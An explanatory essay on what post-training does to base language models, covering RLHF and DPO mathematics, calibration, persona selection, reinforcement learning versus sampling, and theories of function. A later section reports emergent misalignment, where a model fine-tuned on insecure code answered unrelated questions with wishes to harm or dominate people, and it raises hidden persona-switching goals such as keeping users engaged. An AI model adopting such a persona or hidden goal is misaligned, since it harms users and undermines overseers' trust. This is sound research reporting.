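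Schooling counts as experience, and the rule about practice applies to people as well. Intelligence tests are meant for people who haven't practised for them, so a child's high score means less if she has spent months on similar questions. Most schooling isn't practice for a particular test, and Chollet remarks that children learn many things of no immediate use, which prepare them for situations they haven't met. Pretraining on a wide range of text may do something similar for a model, and he would count that as preparation too.

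The comparison between Astra and human players counts only moves within each game, leaving out the players' decades of life and the model's training. Astra, with its prior knowledge, needed less experience of a new game than most people did with theirs. Deciding which learns more efficiently in Chollet's sense would also require measuring how much of that prior knowledge was relevant to the games, and nobody has done this for either.

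## What human-feedback training changes

Astra's success with unfamiliar games depended on all its earlier training, from pretraining to the last round of fine-tuning. Researchers can find out what one stage contributes by comparing the same model before and after it. Such comparisons are relevant to the dispute in The Argument between Piper, who credits the later stages with almost all the intelligent behaviour, and the reader who thinks almost all the information is in the base model. RLHF is a good stage to study because its objective has an exact mathematical solution.

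### From preferences to a reward

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method of human-feedback training. Developers start with a model already fine-tuned on examples of good responses. The model writes two responses to each prompt, and a person chooses the better one.

The developers then train a second model, the reward model, to read a prompt and a response and output a single number, r. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns two such numbers into a prediction of which response people will prefer:

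P(response 1 preferred) = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂))

The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If response A has a reward of 0 and response B a reward of 1, it predicts that people will prefer B 73% of the time. The reward model's cross-entropy loss is then 0.31 if the person chose B and 1.31 if the person chose A. The reward model is therefore also a predictor, but it predicts people's choices instead of words.

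In the last step, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model to maximise

average reward − β × D(new, original)

"Original" means the model as it was at the start of this step. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the original ones:

D(new, original) = Σ P_new(y) × ln[P_new(y) / P_original(y)]

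The sum covers every possible response y. D is zero if the two models give identical probabilities and positive otherwise, and β sets how heavily the objective penalizes any difference between them.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that developers need the penalty because, without it, the model's best strategy is to give the single highest-scoring response every time, even if many others are nearly as good. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text that the reward model scores accurately.

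### The best possible result

Write P₀ for the original model and P for the new one. The objective is then

J = Σ P(y) × (r(y) − β ln[P(y) / P₀(y)])

Now define a third distribution, which multiplies each original probability by e^(r/β) and divides by the total, Z, so that the results add up to one:

P*(y) = P₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β ln[P*(y) / P₀(y)] + β ln Z. If we put this into the objective, the P₀ terms cancel:

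J = β ln Z − β × D(P, P*)

The first term doesn't depend on the new model. The second is a penalty that is zero only when P equals P*, so P* is the best possible result.

Suppose there are only two responses, A and B. The original model gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3, and their rewards are 0 and 1 respectively.

| β | Weight of A | Weight of B | New probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
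| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 × e = 0.82 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 × e² = 2.22 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 × e¹⁰ = 6,608 | 0.9999 |

With β at 1, the original model scores 0.30 on the objective. A model that always chooses B scores −0.20, because the penalty exceeds the reward. The model that chooses B 54% of the time scores 0.42.

The original model's probabilities still strongly affect the result. A response that had a one-in-a-million probability under that model would need a reward about 14β higher than that of a near-certain response to become equally likely. In the ideal case, RLHF reweights responses the model could already have written. The same formula applies when the reward comes from an automatic check of the answer.

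Real training only approximates this solution. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance.

Rafailov and colleagues used the solution to simplify the method. Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in a comparison of two responses. This let them train the language model directly on people's choices, with a loss like the reward model's and no reinforcement learning. In theory, their method, DPO, has the same optimum as the original method. We can therefore infer little about the model developers are aiming for from whether they call this stage reinforcement learning or classification.

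### Whether the result still predicts text

After RLHF, the model still gives every possible next token a probability, but that probability no longer estimates how often the token would come next in text like the base model's training data. The base model's 0.3 for B is such an estimate, and one could check it against a collection of similar text. Halving β changes the tuned model's 0.54 to 0.76, even though B's frequency in such text stays the same.

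Korbak and colleagues interpret tuning as an approximate Bayesian update, with the original model as the prior and e^(r/β) as the evidence. The update works like a filter. If the original model wrote many responses, and we kept every B and kept each A with a probability of 1/e, or 37%, then 54% of the remaining responses would be B. On this view, the tuned model predicts a filtered collection of text that nobody has produced.

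This is a legitimate but weak sense of "predictor", because any probability distribution correctly predicts the text one would get by sampling from it. The interpretation is informative only because it connects the new probabilities to the old ones, and Korbak and colleagues admit that it leaves some regularities of real training unexplained. For example, it doesn't explain why reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence in an earlier experiment.

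### A small model that people preferred

The best-known comparison is OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good responses and rank the model's own. Training used about 13,000 prompts for the first fine-tuning stage, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. OpenAI called the resulting versions of GPT-3 InstructGPT.

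Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT's responses to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to the GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where everything in the response should come from the prompt, such as summarising, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. They could also follow some instructions in languages other than English, although over 96% of the fine-tuning data was in English.

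Other contractors, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences, so InstructGPT hadn't just learned the tastes of its trainers. But the comparison with GPT-3 doesn't isolate the effect of human feedback. Evaluators preferred InstructGPT's responses 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good responses. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on responses written by the training contractors, with the ordinary next-token loss, improved it further before any reinforcement learning.

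The result supports Piper if the question is what makes a model useful. It doesn't refute the reader, because preference ratings don't measure how much information a model contains, and the small model presumably contained much less than the large one it beat.

RLHF also made the models worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. To reduce this decline, Ouyang and colleagues added a term to the objective that rewarded the model for predicting pretraining text. InstructGPT was therefore still being trained on next-token prediction, as well as on the reward, in its final stage of training.

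### Confidence before and after

A model is well calibrated if it gets about 70% of answers right when it gives them a probability of 70%. In an early comparison on multiple-choice questions, OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 found an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.7 percentage points for the base model and 7.4 points after further training that included RLHF.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to open-ended questions. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning, so the researchers sampled 50 responses to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. In over 650 experiments on models with half a billion to 72 billion weights, nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, and size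 made little difference.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain the base model's calibration by its training objective. Suppose a base model is 70% confident on some set of questions but right on only 60% of them. Giving less probability to its preferred answers would lower its loss, so training should already have found this easy improvement. This works only if the network can estimate how likely each answer is before it starts writing, because it has to adjust the probabilities from the first token. They prove some steps of the argument and treat the whole as a conjecture that their experiments support.

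RLHF removes this pressure. Suppose a calibrated base model gives its preferred answers a probability of 0.7, and the reward model scores each of them 1 point above the alternatives, whether or not it is correct. With β at 0.5, the formula raises the probability to 0.95. The answers are no better than before, so the model is now overconfident by 25 points. (These figures are invented.)

Three versions of the same Mistral model fit this account. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example responses were better calibrated than a third version that was also trained on preferences with DPO. The type of loss therefore seems to matter more than whether developers fine-tuned the model at all. But poor calibration isn't a reliable sign of training on preferences. Base models also became badly underconfident on mathematics when they wrote out their reasoning first, probably because they couldn't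 predict where it would lead.

The damage to calibration is sometimes large, but it isn't always permanent. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports an average gap of 21.2 points between GPT-4o's confidence and its accuracy, which fell to 7.0 when the researchers used a pretrained Gemma model's confidence to correct it. Some tuned models are well calibrated without correction. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), answers that GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5 at a similar level of confidence.

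### The case that tuning is shallow

Other evidence suggests that fine-tuning adds little to a base model. In *LIMA* (2023), Chunting Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 65 billion weights on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompt-response pairs, with no reinforcement learning. Raters judged its responses equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. The researchers proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning teaches it which style to use with people.

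In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues had a tuned version of Llama 2 write responses, then checked how highly the base model ranked each token. The tuned model's token was the base model's first choice at about 78% of positions and among its top three at about 92%. The two models differed mostly on stylistic tokens, such as linking phrases and safety warnings.

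Neither result shows that the change is unimportant. GPT-4 still won most of its comparisons with LIMA, and a small amount of data can have a large effect. The token comparison is also biased toward agreement, because at every position the base model was continuing text that the tuned model had written. A base model given "I'm sorry, but I can't" will probably continue with a refusal, even if it would never have started one. In a 200-token response, 78% agreement leaves 44 positions where the base model's top choice is a different token, and the first of these differences can change the rest of the response.

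Like the token counts, studies of model internals suggest that tuning keeps much of the base model. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) finds that probes can read emotional content from base models as accurately as from tuned ones. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) reports that features found in a base model usually still work after tuning, and that in one study under 1% of features were specific to the tuned model. But the new features often concern the behaviour that tuning changes, such as refusals and answers about the model's own emotions. Marks and colleagues also warn that current methods may be better at finding reused features than new ones.

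Two experiments gave opposite results on whether fine-tuning can add an ability. In one, models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining data. In the other, small models fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles seemed to gain an ability they had lacked.

Lin points out that fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. RLHF is therefore not a filter that one could remove to reveal the real model underneath. A product may have separate filters, which an engineer can switch off without changing the weights.

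### The assistant as a character

If tuning mostly selects among things a base model could already write, it may also select who seems to be writing. A base model can continue a politician's speech or a quarrel between two characters in a novel. *Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, distinguishes the model from the characters in its text, as we distinguish the laws of physics from the objects they govern.

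Shanahan developed a similar view with two colleagues in *Role play with large language models* (2023), using the game of twenty questions. A person answering the questions thinks of an object beforehand. A chatbot names an object at the end that fits its answers, but if it generates that last reply again, it may name a different object that fits equally well, because it hadn't settled on one. Shanahan and his colleagues conclude that a chatbot is better understood as maintaining many possible characters, which the conversation gradually narrows down.

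Marks and colleagues at Anthropic developed these ideas into the persona selection model. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many personas, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. It adds that the Assistant may be assembled from fragments of many speakers, and so may inherit values its developers did not intend.

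Some of the evidence that the Assistant borrows from human characters comes from odd behaviour that nobody would deliberately reward. Claude has written about sugar cravings in terms of "our ancestors" and "our biology". A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

In one training experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model on many statements that an AI called Pangolin responds in German, but on no examples of it doing so. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on third-person stories about human characters changed the assistant's own traits, even though the stories never mentioned the assistant.

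*The Assistant Axis* (2026) recorded models' activations as they responded as various characters, and found one direction that separated the Assistant from the others. Marks and colleagues report that the same direction exists in the base models, where it appears to represent helpful, professional people. Pushing activations along this direction, away from the Assistant, seemed to make the tuned models lose track of being AI assistants.

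The theory can explain so many behaviours that it is hard to disprove. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 got the sum right in its reasoning, answered that the equation was incorrect, then apologised and said it was true. Few people would do this. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model tried and failed to portray a consistent character. That may be right, but if every unhuman mistake is explained this way, such mistakes can't be evidence against the theory.

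Marks and colleagues are also unsure how much of a system's behaviour the Assistant explains. On one view, the model only runs the simulation, like an operating system, and all goals belong to the characters. On the opposite view, the model is an alien creature with its own goals that wears the Assistant as a mask. On a view between these, a simple mechanism might switch between personas to serve a goal that no single persona has, such as keeping users engaged.

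One experiment bears on the simplest view, that a tuned model is still purely a predictor. Researchers wrote a message in which a user says a coin toss will decide which of two tasks the model gets, then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the user's message, although its fine-tuning had concentrated on the assistant's replies. In one version, heads meant a problem about dice and tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, it favoured whichever result led to the task it preferred, while its base model usually gave the two results about even chances.

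An accurate predictor of coin tosses would have stayed near 50%, so later training changed more than the assistant's replies. All three views can explain this. The model itself may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, or the Assistant's traits may carry over into everything the model writes. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) also finds that the Assistant isn't just one character among many. It cites studies in which some tuned models could recognise their own writing but base models couldn't.

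Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter account of the theory, expresses confidence that the theory captures an important part of how assistants behave, but less confidence that it is complete. That seems a fair reading of the evidence, most of which doesn't distinguish between the rival views.

### What fine-tuning on insecure code taught

The persona theory is most useful for explaining a result called emergent misalignment. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant responds to ordinary programming requests with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaws. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, about a fifth of its answers were seriously misaligned, including some that expressed a wish to harm or dominate people.

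The researchers used the ordinary next-token loss, so "trained to predict these programs" described the task completely, but it was a poor guide to what the model learned. When the user in the prompts asks for insecure code, a model trained on the same programs doesn't become broadly misaligned. As Marks and colleagues put it, a parent who praises a child for bullying teaches something different from one who praises the child for playing a bully on stage.

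In their explanation, each example is evidence about what kind of character would write it. Suppose the model starts with odds of 999 to 1 that the assistant is well-meaning. Suppose also that a malicious assistant inserts a flaw without being asked 80% of the time, and a well-meaning one does so by accident 2% of the time. Each flawed program multiplies the odds of malice by 40, so its probability rises to 4% after one program, 62% after two and 98% after three. If the user asked for the flaw, both kinds of assistant would supply it, and the odds would not change.

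Work on the network's internals supports this explanation. Researchers at OpenAI found a feature in GPT-4o that became more active after such fine-tuning and was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Amplifying it made the model's answers more misaligned, and suppressing it made them less so. The fine-tuning seems to have strengthened a kind of character that the model could already represent.

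The Bayesian calculation predicts the direction of the change correctly but overestimates its size. After thousands of flawed programs, an ideal reasoner with these odds would have been practically certain that the assistant was malicious, yet the model gave acceptable answers to most of the questions. Marks and colleagues themselves think it is too strong to treat fine-tuning as just updating on evidence about the speaker.

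## Whether reward for correct answers adds abilities or selects them

Developers can reward a model for responses that people like or, in mathematics and programming, for answers that pass an automatic check for correctness. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that training with these automatic checks had become a major new stage in 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025). He says that during this stage models "spontaneously develop strategies" that look like reasoning, such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations. Researchers disagree about whether the training creates these strategies or makes the model use ones it already had.

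### Attempts, checks and updates

Xu (2026), in *An Expectation-Maximization Perspective on Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, describes a simple version of the method. The model writes several solutions to each problem, drawing tokens at random so that the solutions differ. A program scores each solution, typically 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Leaving out a rescaling step, training then adjusts the weights to raise the average of

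(reward − baseline) × ln P(solution)

The baseline is the average reward, and ln P(solution) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the solution's tokens. The model then writes new solutions with its updated weights, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose a batch contains four attempts at one problem, and only one is right. The average reward is 0.25, so the correct solution gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. Every token in a solution gets the same weight, so the update also favours any pointless detour in the correct solution and penalises the good steps in the wrong ones. If all four attempts are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

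As with human feedback, the ideal result of one round only reweights what the model could already write. With rewards of 0 and 1, Xu's version keeps the correct solutions in their old proportions and removes the rest. Real training departs from this ideal because the model uses the same weights for every problem, so training on one problem can change its chance of solving another.

### Whether this is still prediction

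Pretraining always supplies a next token for the model to match. Boris the Brave's *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term* (2026) gives the example of "on" after "The cat sat". A model halfway through its own solution to a new problem has no such token to match. Many next tokens could lead to a correct result, and the checker evaluates only the finished solution.

Garrin McGoldrick makes a similar point about chess in an article that Stephen Downes (2026) quotes. One program predicts the move a grandmaster would probably play. Another picks the move most likely to win, having learned partly from games it generated itself. McGoldrick thinks it would be strange to call the second program a next-move predictor. Even if that program can be said to predict which moves win, a language model's probabilities after reinforcement learning don't predict which words lead to correct answers. The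 model may give one word a probability near 1 at the start of nearly every solution and still get half of the solutions wrong.

Scott Alexander suggests in Astral Codex Ten that children learn to add partly because adding is the only way to predict the teacher's next word after "three plus three is". Pretraining resembles this lesson, while reinforcement learning on checkable answers is more like marking sums the child has done herself.

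In The Argument, Kelsey Piper proposes replacing "next-token predictor" with a description of the model as a machine that finds the response its creators will approve of most. This fits training on human feedback fairly well, but it fits training with reward for correct answers less well, because a checker can accept a proof whether or not anyone likes it.

Mathematically, though, the two kinds of training are close. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision*, show that next-token training can be written as a reward problem that lasts for one token. If x is the token that actually came next, the direction in which pretraining changes the weights is

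∇ ln P(x) = Σ P(a) × r(a) × ∇ ln P(a)

The sum covers every token a in the vocabulary. The right-hand side is the standard formula for raising an average reward, where the reward r(a) is 1/P(x) if a is the true token and 0 otherwise. If the true token is "Paris", its reward is 1.25 when the model gives it a probability of 0.8, and 100 when the model gives it a probability of only 0.01.

Dividing the reward by the model's probability for a token gives unlikely tokens a larger reward, so the best model matches the proportions in the data. In the example of the seven-year-old's exercise book, 70% of the children wrote 42 and 30% wrote 32. If the reward were always 1 for matching the child's answer, a model that always wrote 42 would get an average reward of 0.7, while one that matched the children's proportions would get 0.58, so the best strategy would be to ignore the rarer answer. The divided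 reward also changes as the model's probabilities change, whereas a checker applies the same standard throughout training.

Pretraining also uses text that already exists and has a reward for each token, whereas in reinforcement learning the model writes the text and may produce thousands of tokens before it receives a single score. But if developers kept only the correct solutions and trained the model on them with the ordinary next-token loss, it would again be learning to predict text, though text it had written itself. The new information comes from the checker, which determines which solutions the model learns from.

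### Counting attempts

To find out whether this training adds abilities, researchers often compare models by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a test has two problems. A base model has a 5% chance of solving each one, while a tuned model has a 90% chance on the first and no chance on the second.

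| | First problem | Second problem | Average, 1 attempt | Average, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 5% | 5% | 96% |
| Tuned model | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The tuned model scores nine times as high as the base model with one attempt, but the base model scores higher from 14 attempts onwards. After tuning, the model is far more reliable on one problem but can no longer solve the other.

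Since nobody knows p exactly, researchers draw m samples, count the c correct ones, and use a formula that Wu and colleagues give:

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

Here C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from m. If one of four samples is correct, three of the six possible pairs contain it, so pass@2 is 50%.

### Base models that catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did most to start the dispute. It compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. For mathematics, it used versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion weights and a Llama model with 8 billion. These models had gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, an approach DeepSeek had used in its work on DeepSeek-R1. They therefore had no fine-tuning on worked solutions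 in between, which could itself have added abilities.

The tuned models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest base model was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. On a set of competition problems, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the tuned model ever solved.

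With so many attempts, a model may reach the right answer by guessing. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for school students, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one at least once in 1,000 attempts about 63% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. The base model had produced at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 out of 25 problems in one set of school mathematics problems, and for five out of six in the 2024 AIME, leaving out one unclear case. The pattern was the same in programming, where it is almost impossible to guess a program that passes every test.

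The tuned models may score lower at large k because their outputs are less varied, and a model that keeps writing nearly the same solution gains little from extra attempts. When the researchers raised the temperature until the tuned model's outputs were as varied as the base model's, the tuned model improved slightly but still scored below the base model, so the loss of variety explains only part of the gap.

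Yue and colleagues also claim that the tuned models' reasoning was already present in the base models. They used perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token, to measure how well a base model predicted a tuned model's solutions to two problems. The base model predicted these solutions at least as well as most of its own.

The perplexity evidence is weaker than the count of solved problems, both because it covers only two problems and because an average over many easy tokens can hide a few decisive ones. Suppose a solution has 1,000 tokens, and the base model is nearly certain of 990 of them but gives each of the other ten a probability of 1%. The perplexity is only about 1.05, close to the minimum of 1, yet the base model would get all ten tokens right only once in 10²⁰ attempts.

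### Better sampling from the base model

If reinforcement learning only makes good solutions more likely, a better way of sampling from the base model might achieve the same thing. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this without training or a checker. Their method raises the probability of each whole solution to a power, such as 4, and rescales the results, which favours solutions that are already likely under the base model.

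Lowering the temperature differs from Karan and Du's method because it adjusts probabilities one token at a time. Suppose one first word leads to a single solution with probability 0.4, while another leads to two solutions with probability 0.3 each. The second word has a total probability of 0.6, so at a temperature of 0.25 the model picks it about 84% of the time. If we instead raise the probabilities of the whole solutions to the fourth power and rescale them to sum to 1, the single solution gets about 61%. Karan and Du's method thus accounts for the fact that a more likely first word can lead only to less likely solutions.

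Karan and Du approximate the result by repeated rewriting, because nobody can list every possible solution. The program writes a draft, picks a random point in it and has the model rewrite everything after that point. It then uses the probabilities of the two versions to decide which to keep. They report that this method nearly matched reinforcement learning on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, and beat it on a test in programming, which was outside the subject of the training. The method also kept the solutions varied. A follow-up with the same main title, *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), reports better results from choosing where to start rewriting based on the structure of the reasoning.

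These results would strongly support selection if they held generally, but a later test was much less favourable. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applied Karan and Du's method to three other base models. On MATH500, the method improved accuracy by 2.4 to 3.5 percentage points over ordinary sampling, but the models trained with reinforcement learning scored roughly 8 to 12 points higher still. On AIME problems, it gave no consistent improvement. The method also made the base model more likely to repeat itself or stop without an answer, so the limit of 8,192 tokens may have lowered its scores. Even so, making likely solutions likelier isn't always enough to reproduce the effect of reinforcement learning.

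### A few different choices

Zhang and colleagues then looked for the token choices that raised accuracy. They used reinforcement learning alone to train a copy of a Qwen3 base model with 4 billion weights, which raised accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then ran both models side by side to write each solution. They sampled each token from the base model unless the two models' top choices differed, in which case they used the trained model's choice.

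The base model wrote about 96% of the tokens this way, yet the combination scored 18.4%, achieving about 90% of the improvement (95% confidence interval: 77% to 109%).

| How the solution is written | Correct on one attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same opening, with the base model's own top choice where the models disagree | 14.7% |
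| The trained model's choice where the models disagree | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

The trained model nearly always opened with "Alright, I have this problem". Making the base model begin with "Alright" produced about a third of the improvement. That one word seems unlikely to give the model any new mathematics. It more likely leads the model to produce the kind of text in which people work carefully through a problem. This fits the idea that training brings out abilities the base model already had.

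The later choices contributed more and are harder to dismiss. The trained model also wrote "Wait" far more often than the base model, but neither inserting such words by fixed rules nor replacing the trained model's choices with the base model's most likely ones reproduced the benefit. The combined solutions averaged about 6,200 tokens, so 4% is about 250 choices per solution. A chess player who gets a grandmaster's advice on one move in 25 may win many more games, but we would not conclude that she already knew those moves.

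The combination also solved 67.5% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. Taking a few choices from the trained model gave the combination most of that model's accuracy while keeping more of the base model's variety. With 16 attempts, however, the trained model solved 40% of the problems and the base model 30%, so the advantage of training isn't limited to the first attempt. This is consistent with the results of Yue and colleagues, whose base models often needed more attempts to catch up.

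### How training could add something

Reward may create abilities even though a model learns nothing from a problem it never solves, because skills practised on easier problems could make harder ones solvable. Suppose a base model gets each step of a calculation right half the time, independently of the others. It solves a five-step problem about once in 32 attempts, which is often enough for reward to have an effect. It would solve a 30-step problem about once in a billion attempts. If practice on short problems raises its accuracy to 99% per step, and the improvement carries over to longer ones, it will solve the 30-step problem about 74% of the time.

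The base model could already do each step in this example, so training only selected those steps. But the base model would not have produced a whole solution in any feasible number of attempts, so for every practical purpose, training created the ability to produce one. The two sides can therefore agree on the facts and still disagree about whether to call that ability "new".

Yue and colleagues found little sign that rewarding correct answers added abilities in the models they tested. They limit their conclusion to current methods and leave open whether much more training would change the result. Increasing the number of attempts per problem from 8 to 32 during training helped a little, but the base model still did better in the end. They point out that reinforcement learning has discovered new strategies in Go and video games, which is a reason to expect more from longer training. But language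 offers vastly more possible moves, and most of them don't lead to a correct answer, so a model that explores at random will rarely earn a reward.

One way round this is to use help from a stronger model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that samples repeatedly from a base model to find problems at or beyond the limit of what it can solve. A teacher then provides guidance on those problems, and reinforcement learning consolidates the new patterns. The method improved both single-attempt accuracy and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. This result is good evidence that training that includes reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a base model can solve, but weak evidence that reward alone can do so, because the teacher supplied information the model lacked.

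Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-weight model that had been fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions. This kind of fine-tuning, called distillation, uses ordinary next-token prediction and no reward. The model solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. In their experiments, predicting a better reasoner's text added abilities, while reward for correct answers did not. However, DeepSeek-R1 had itself been trained with reinforcement learning, so some of what the smaller model learned may have originally come from reward.

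All these comparisons use models with at most 32 billion weights. Repeating them on the strongest systems of 2026 would require versions of the same model from before and after reinforcement learning, and companies rarely release both. The mathematical discoveries of that year can't show whether reinforcement learning added abilities or selected them either, since nobody outside the companies can check how often the base models would have found the same proofs.

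### One success in thousands

If a base model solves a problem once in 2,000 attempts, it is unclear whether it has the ability to solve it. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even a program that picks tokens at random would eventually write a correct solution, given an astronomical number of attempts. Pass@k therefore can't by itself establish an ability, since the random program would also score well at a large enough k.

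Picking one success out of 2,000 attempts by the base model takes about 11 bits of information, since 2¹¹ is 2,048. Finding one particular 100-token solution by drawing tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would take about 1,560 bits. The true figure is lower because many different texts would count as correct, but it is still far more than 11 bits. By this measure, the base model supplies nearly all the information needed to reach a correct solution, and the checker supplies the rest. However, much of the base model's share goes into writing grammatical sentences about the right topic, which a model can do without being able to solve anything.

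In ordinary speech, an ability also involves some reliability. We wouldn't say that someone can hit a bullseye because she has done it once in 2,000 throws. We might still say that a mathematician can solve a problem if she succeeds after 2,000 failures, because she can tell which attempt worked. A base model that succeeds this rarely is useful when an automatic checker, such as a program's tests, can pick out the correct solutions. Without a checker, a user has no easy way to find the one right solution among 2,000. In that case, raising the success rate to 90% gives the user something the base model couldn't provide, even if the base model could already produce every correct solution.

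The answer affects how much of a model's ability we can attribute to text prediction. If reinforcement learning mainly selects abilities, then predicting text built them, and the reader who told Piper that almost all the information is in the base model was largely right. That reader was defending Harper's claim that such systems only guess words, but the claim is less dismissive if learning to guess words produced the ability to solve competition problems. If reinforcement learning instead creates abilities, "it was trained to predict text" leaves out the training that produced them. Experiments so far favour selection for small models with modest amounts of training, though Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that choosing well at a few hundred points in a solution is a substantial part of being able to solve the problem.

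## What a trained model's function is

Reinforcement learning changes what developers optimise a model for, whether or not it adds abilities, so the question of what a single network was trained to do can have several answers. Philosophers discuss a similar problem when they ask what gives an organ or tool one function rather than another, and whether that function can change.

Suppose the training text includes many trivia pages with the question "Can you see the Great Wall of China from the Moon?", and 60% of them have the answer "Yes". That is a popular myth, as the wall is far too narrow to see from there. A base model that gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 predicts these pages as well as possible. If it then writes "Yes", it has produced the most likely continuation, but the answer is false. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the model is for.

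### Function from a history of selection

On the selection account of function, hearts are for pumping blood and not for making a thumping noise, because only the pumping helped animals' ancestors survive. Whether a heart has failed therefore depends only on how well it pumps, so a silent heart could be healthy and a thumping one could be failing.

In 1984 the philosopher Ruth Millikan applied this idea to mental representation, in a theory called teleosemantics. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), a conference paper that rejects this approach for AI, illustrates the theory with frogs. If some brain activity helped ancestral frogs reproduce by carrying information about flies, then the same activity in today's frogs has the function of carrying that information, and it represents flies.

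The history matters because correlation alone can't explain how a state could be wrong. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) gives the example of a horse in poor light triggering an internal state that normally responds to dogs. If a state represented whatever triggers it, this one would represent "dog, or horse in poor light" and could never be wrong. But if its function is to detect dogs, it has misrepresented the horse as a dog.

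Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment is a well-known problem for this view. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles an exact physical duplicate of a living man. The duplicate has no history of selection, so on the strict view its brain states represent nothing, although it talks just as he does. We could also imagine a random number generator that happens to print the weights of a trained assistant. The copy would answer every question as the original does, but on the same view its false "Yes" would not be a malfunction, because no part of it would have a function.

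In Nicholas Shea's version of the theory, functions can come from learning from feedback as well as from evolution. Trained networks can then have functions, though the random copy presumably couldn't until it had learned something.

### Play-Doh and WD-40

In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Downes, Forber and Grzankowski use a similar account, on which a thing's function is what people designed or selected it to do. On this account, the sceptic has a reason to call a language model a token predictor rather than a number cruncher, because developers adjusted its numbers to improve its predictions. But this reason appeals to the model's design history, which usually continues after pretraining.

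Play-Doh was originally a wallpaper cleaner. After children began to play with it, the manufacturer started to sell it as a toy and improve it as one, adding colours and moulds. Downes, Forber and Grzankowski conclude that it became a toy, and is not just a wallpaper cleaner that people use as one. WD-40 was designed to displace water from machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but the three philosophers find little evidence that the company has changed the basic product to make it lubricate better, so they say it is still just a water displacer, however well it lubricates.

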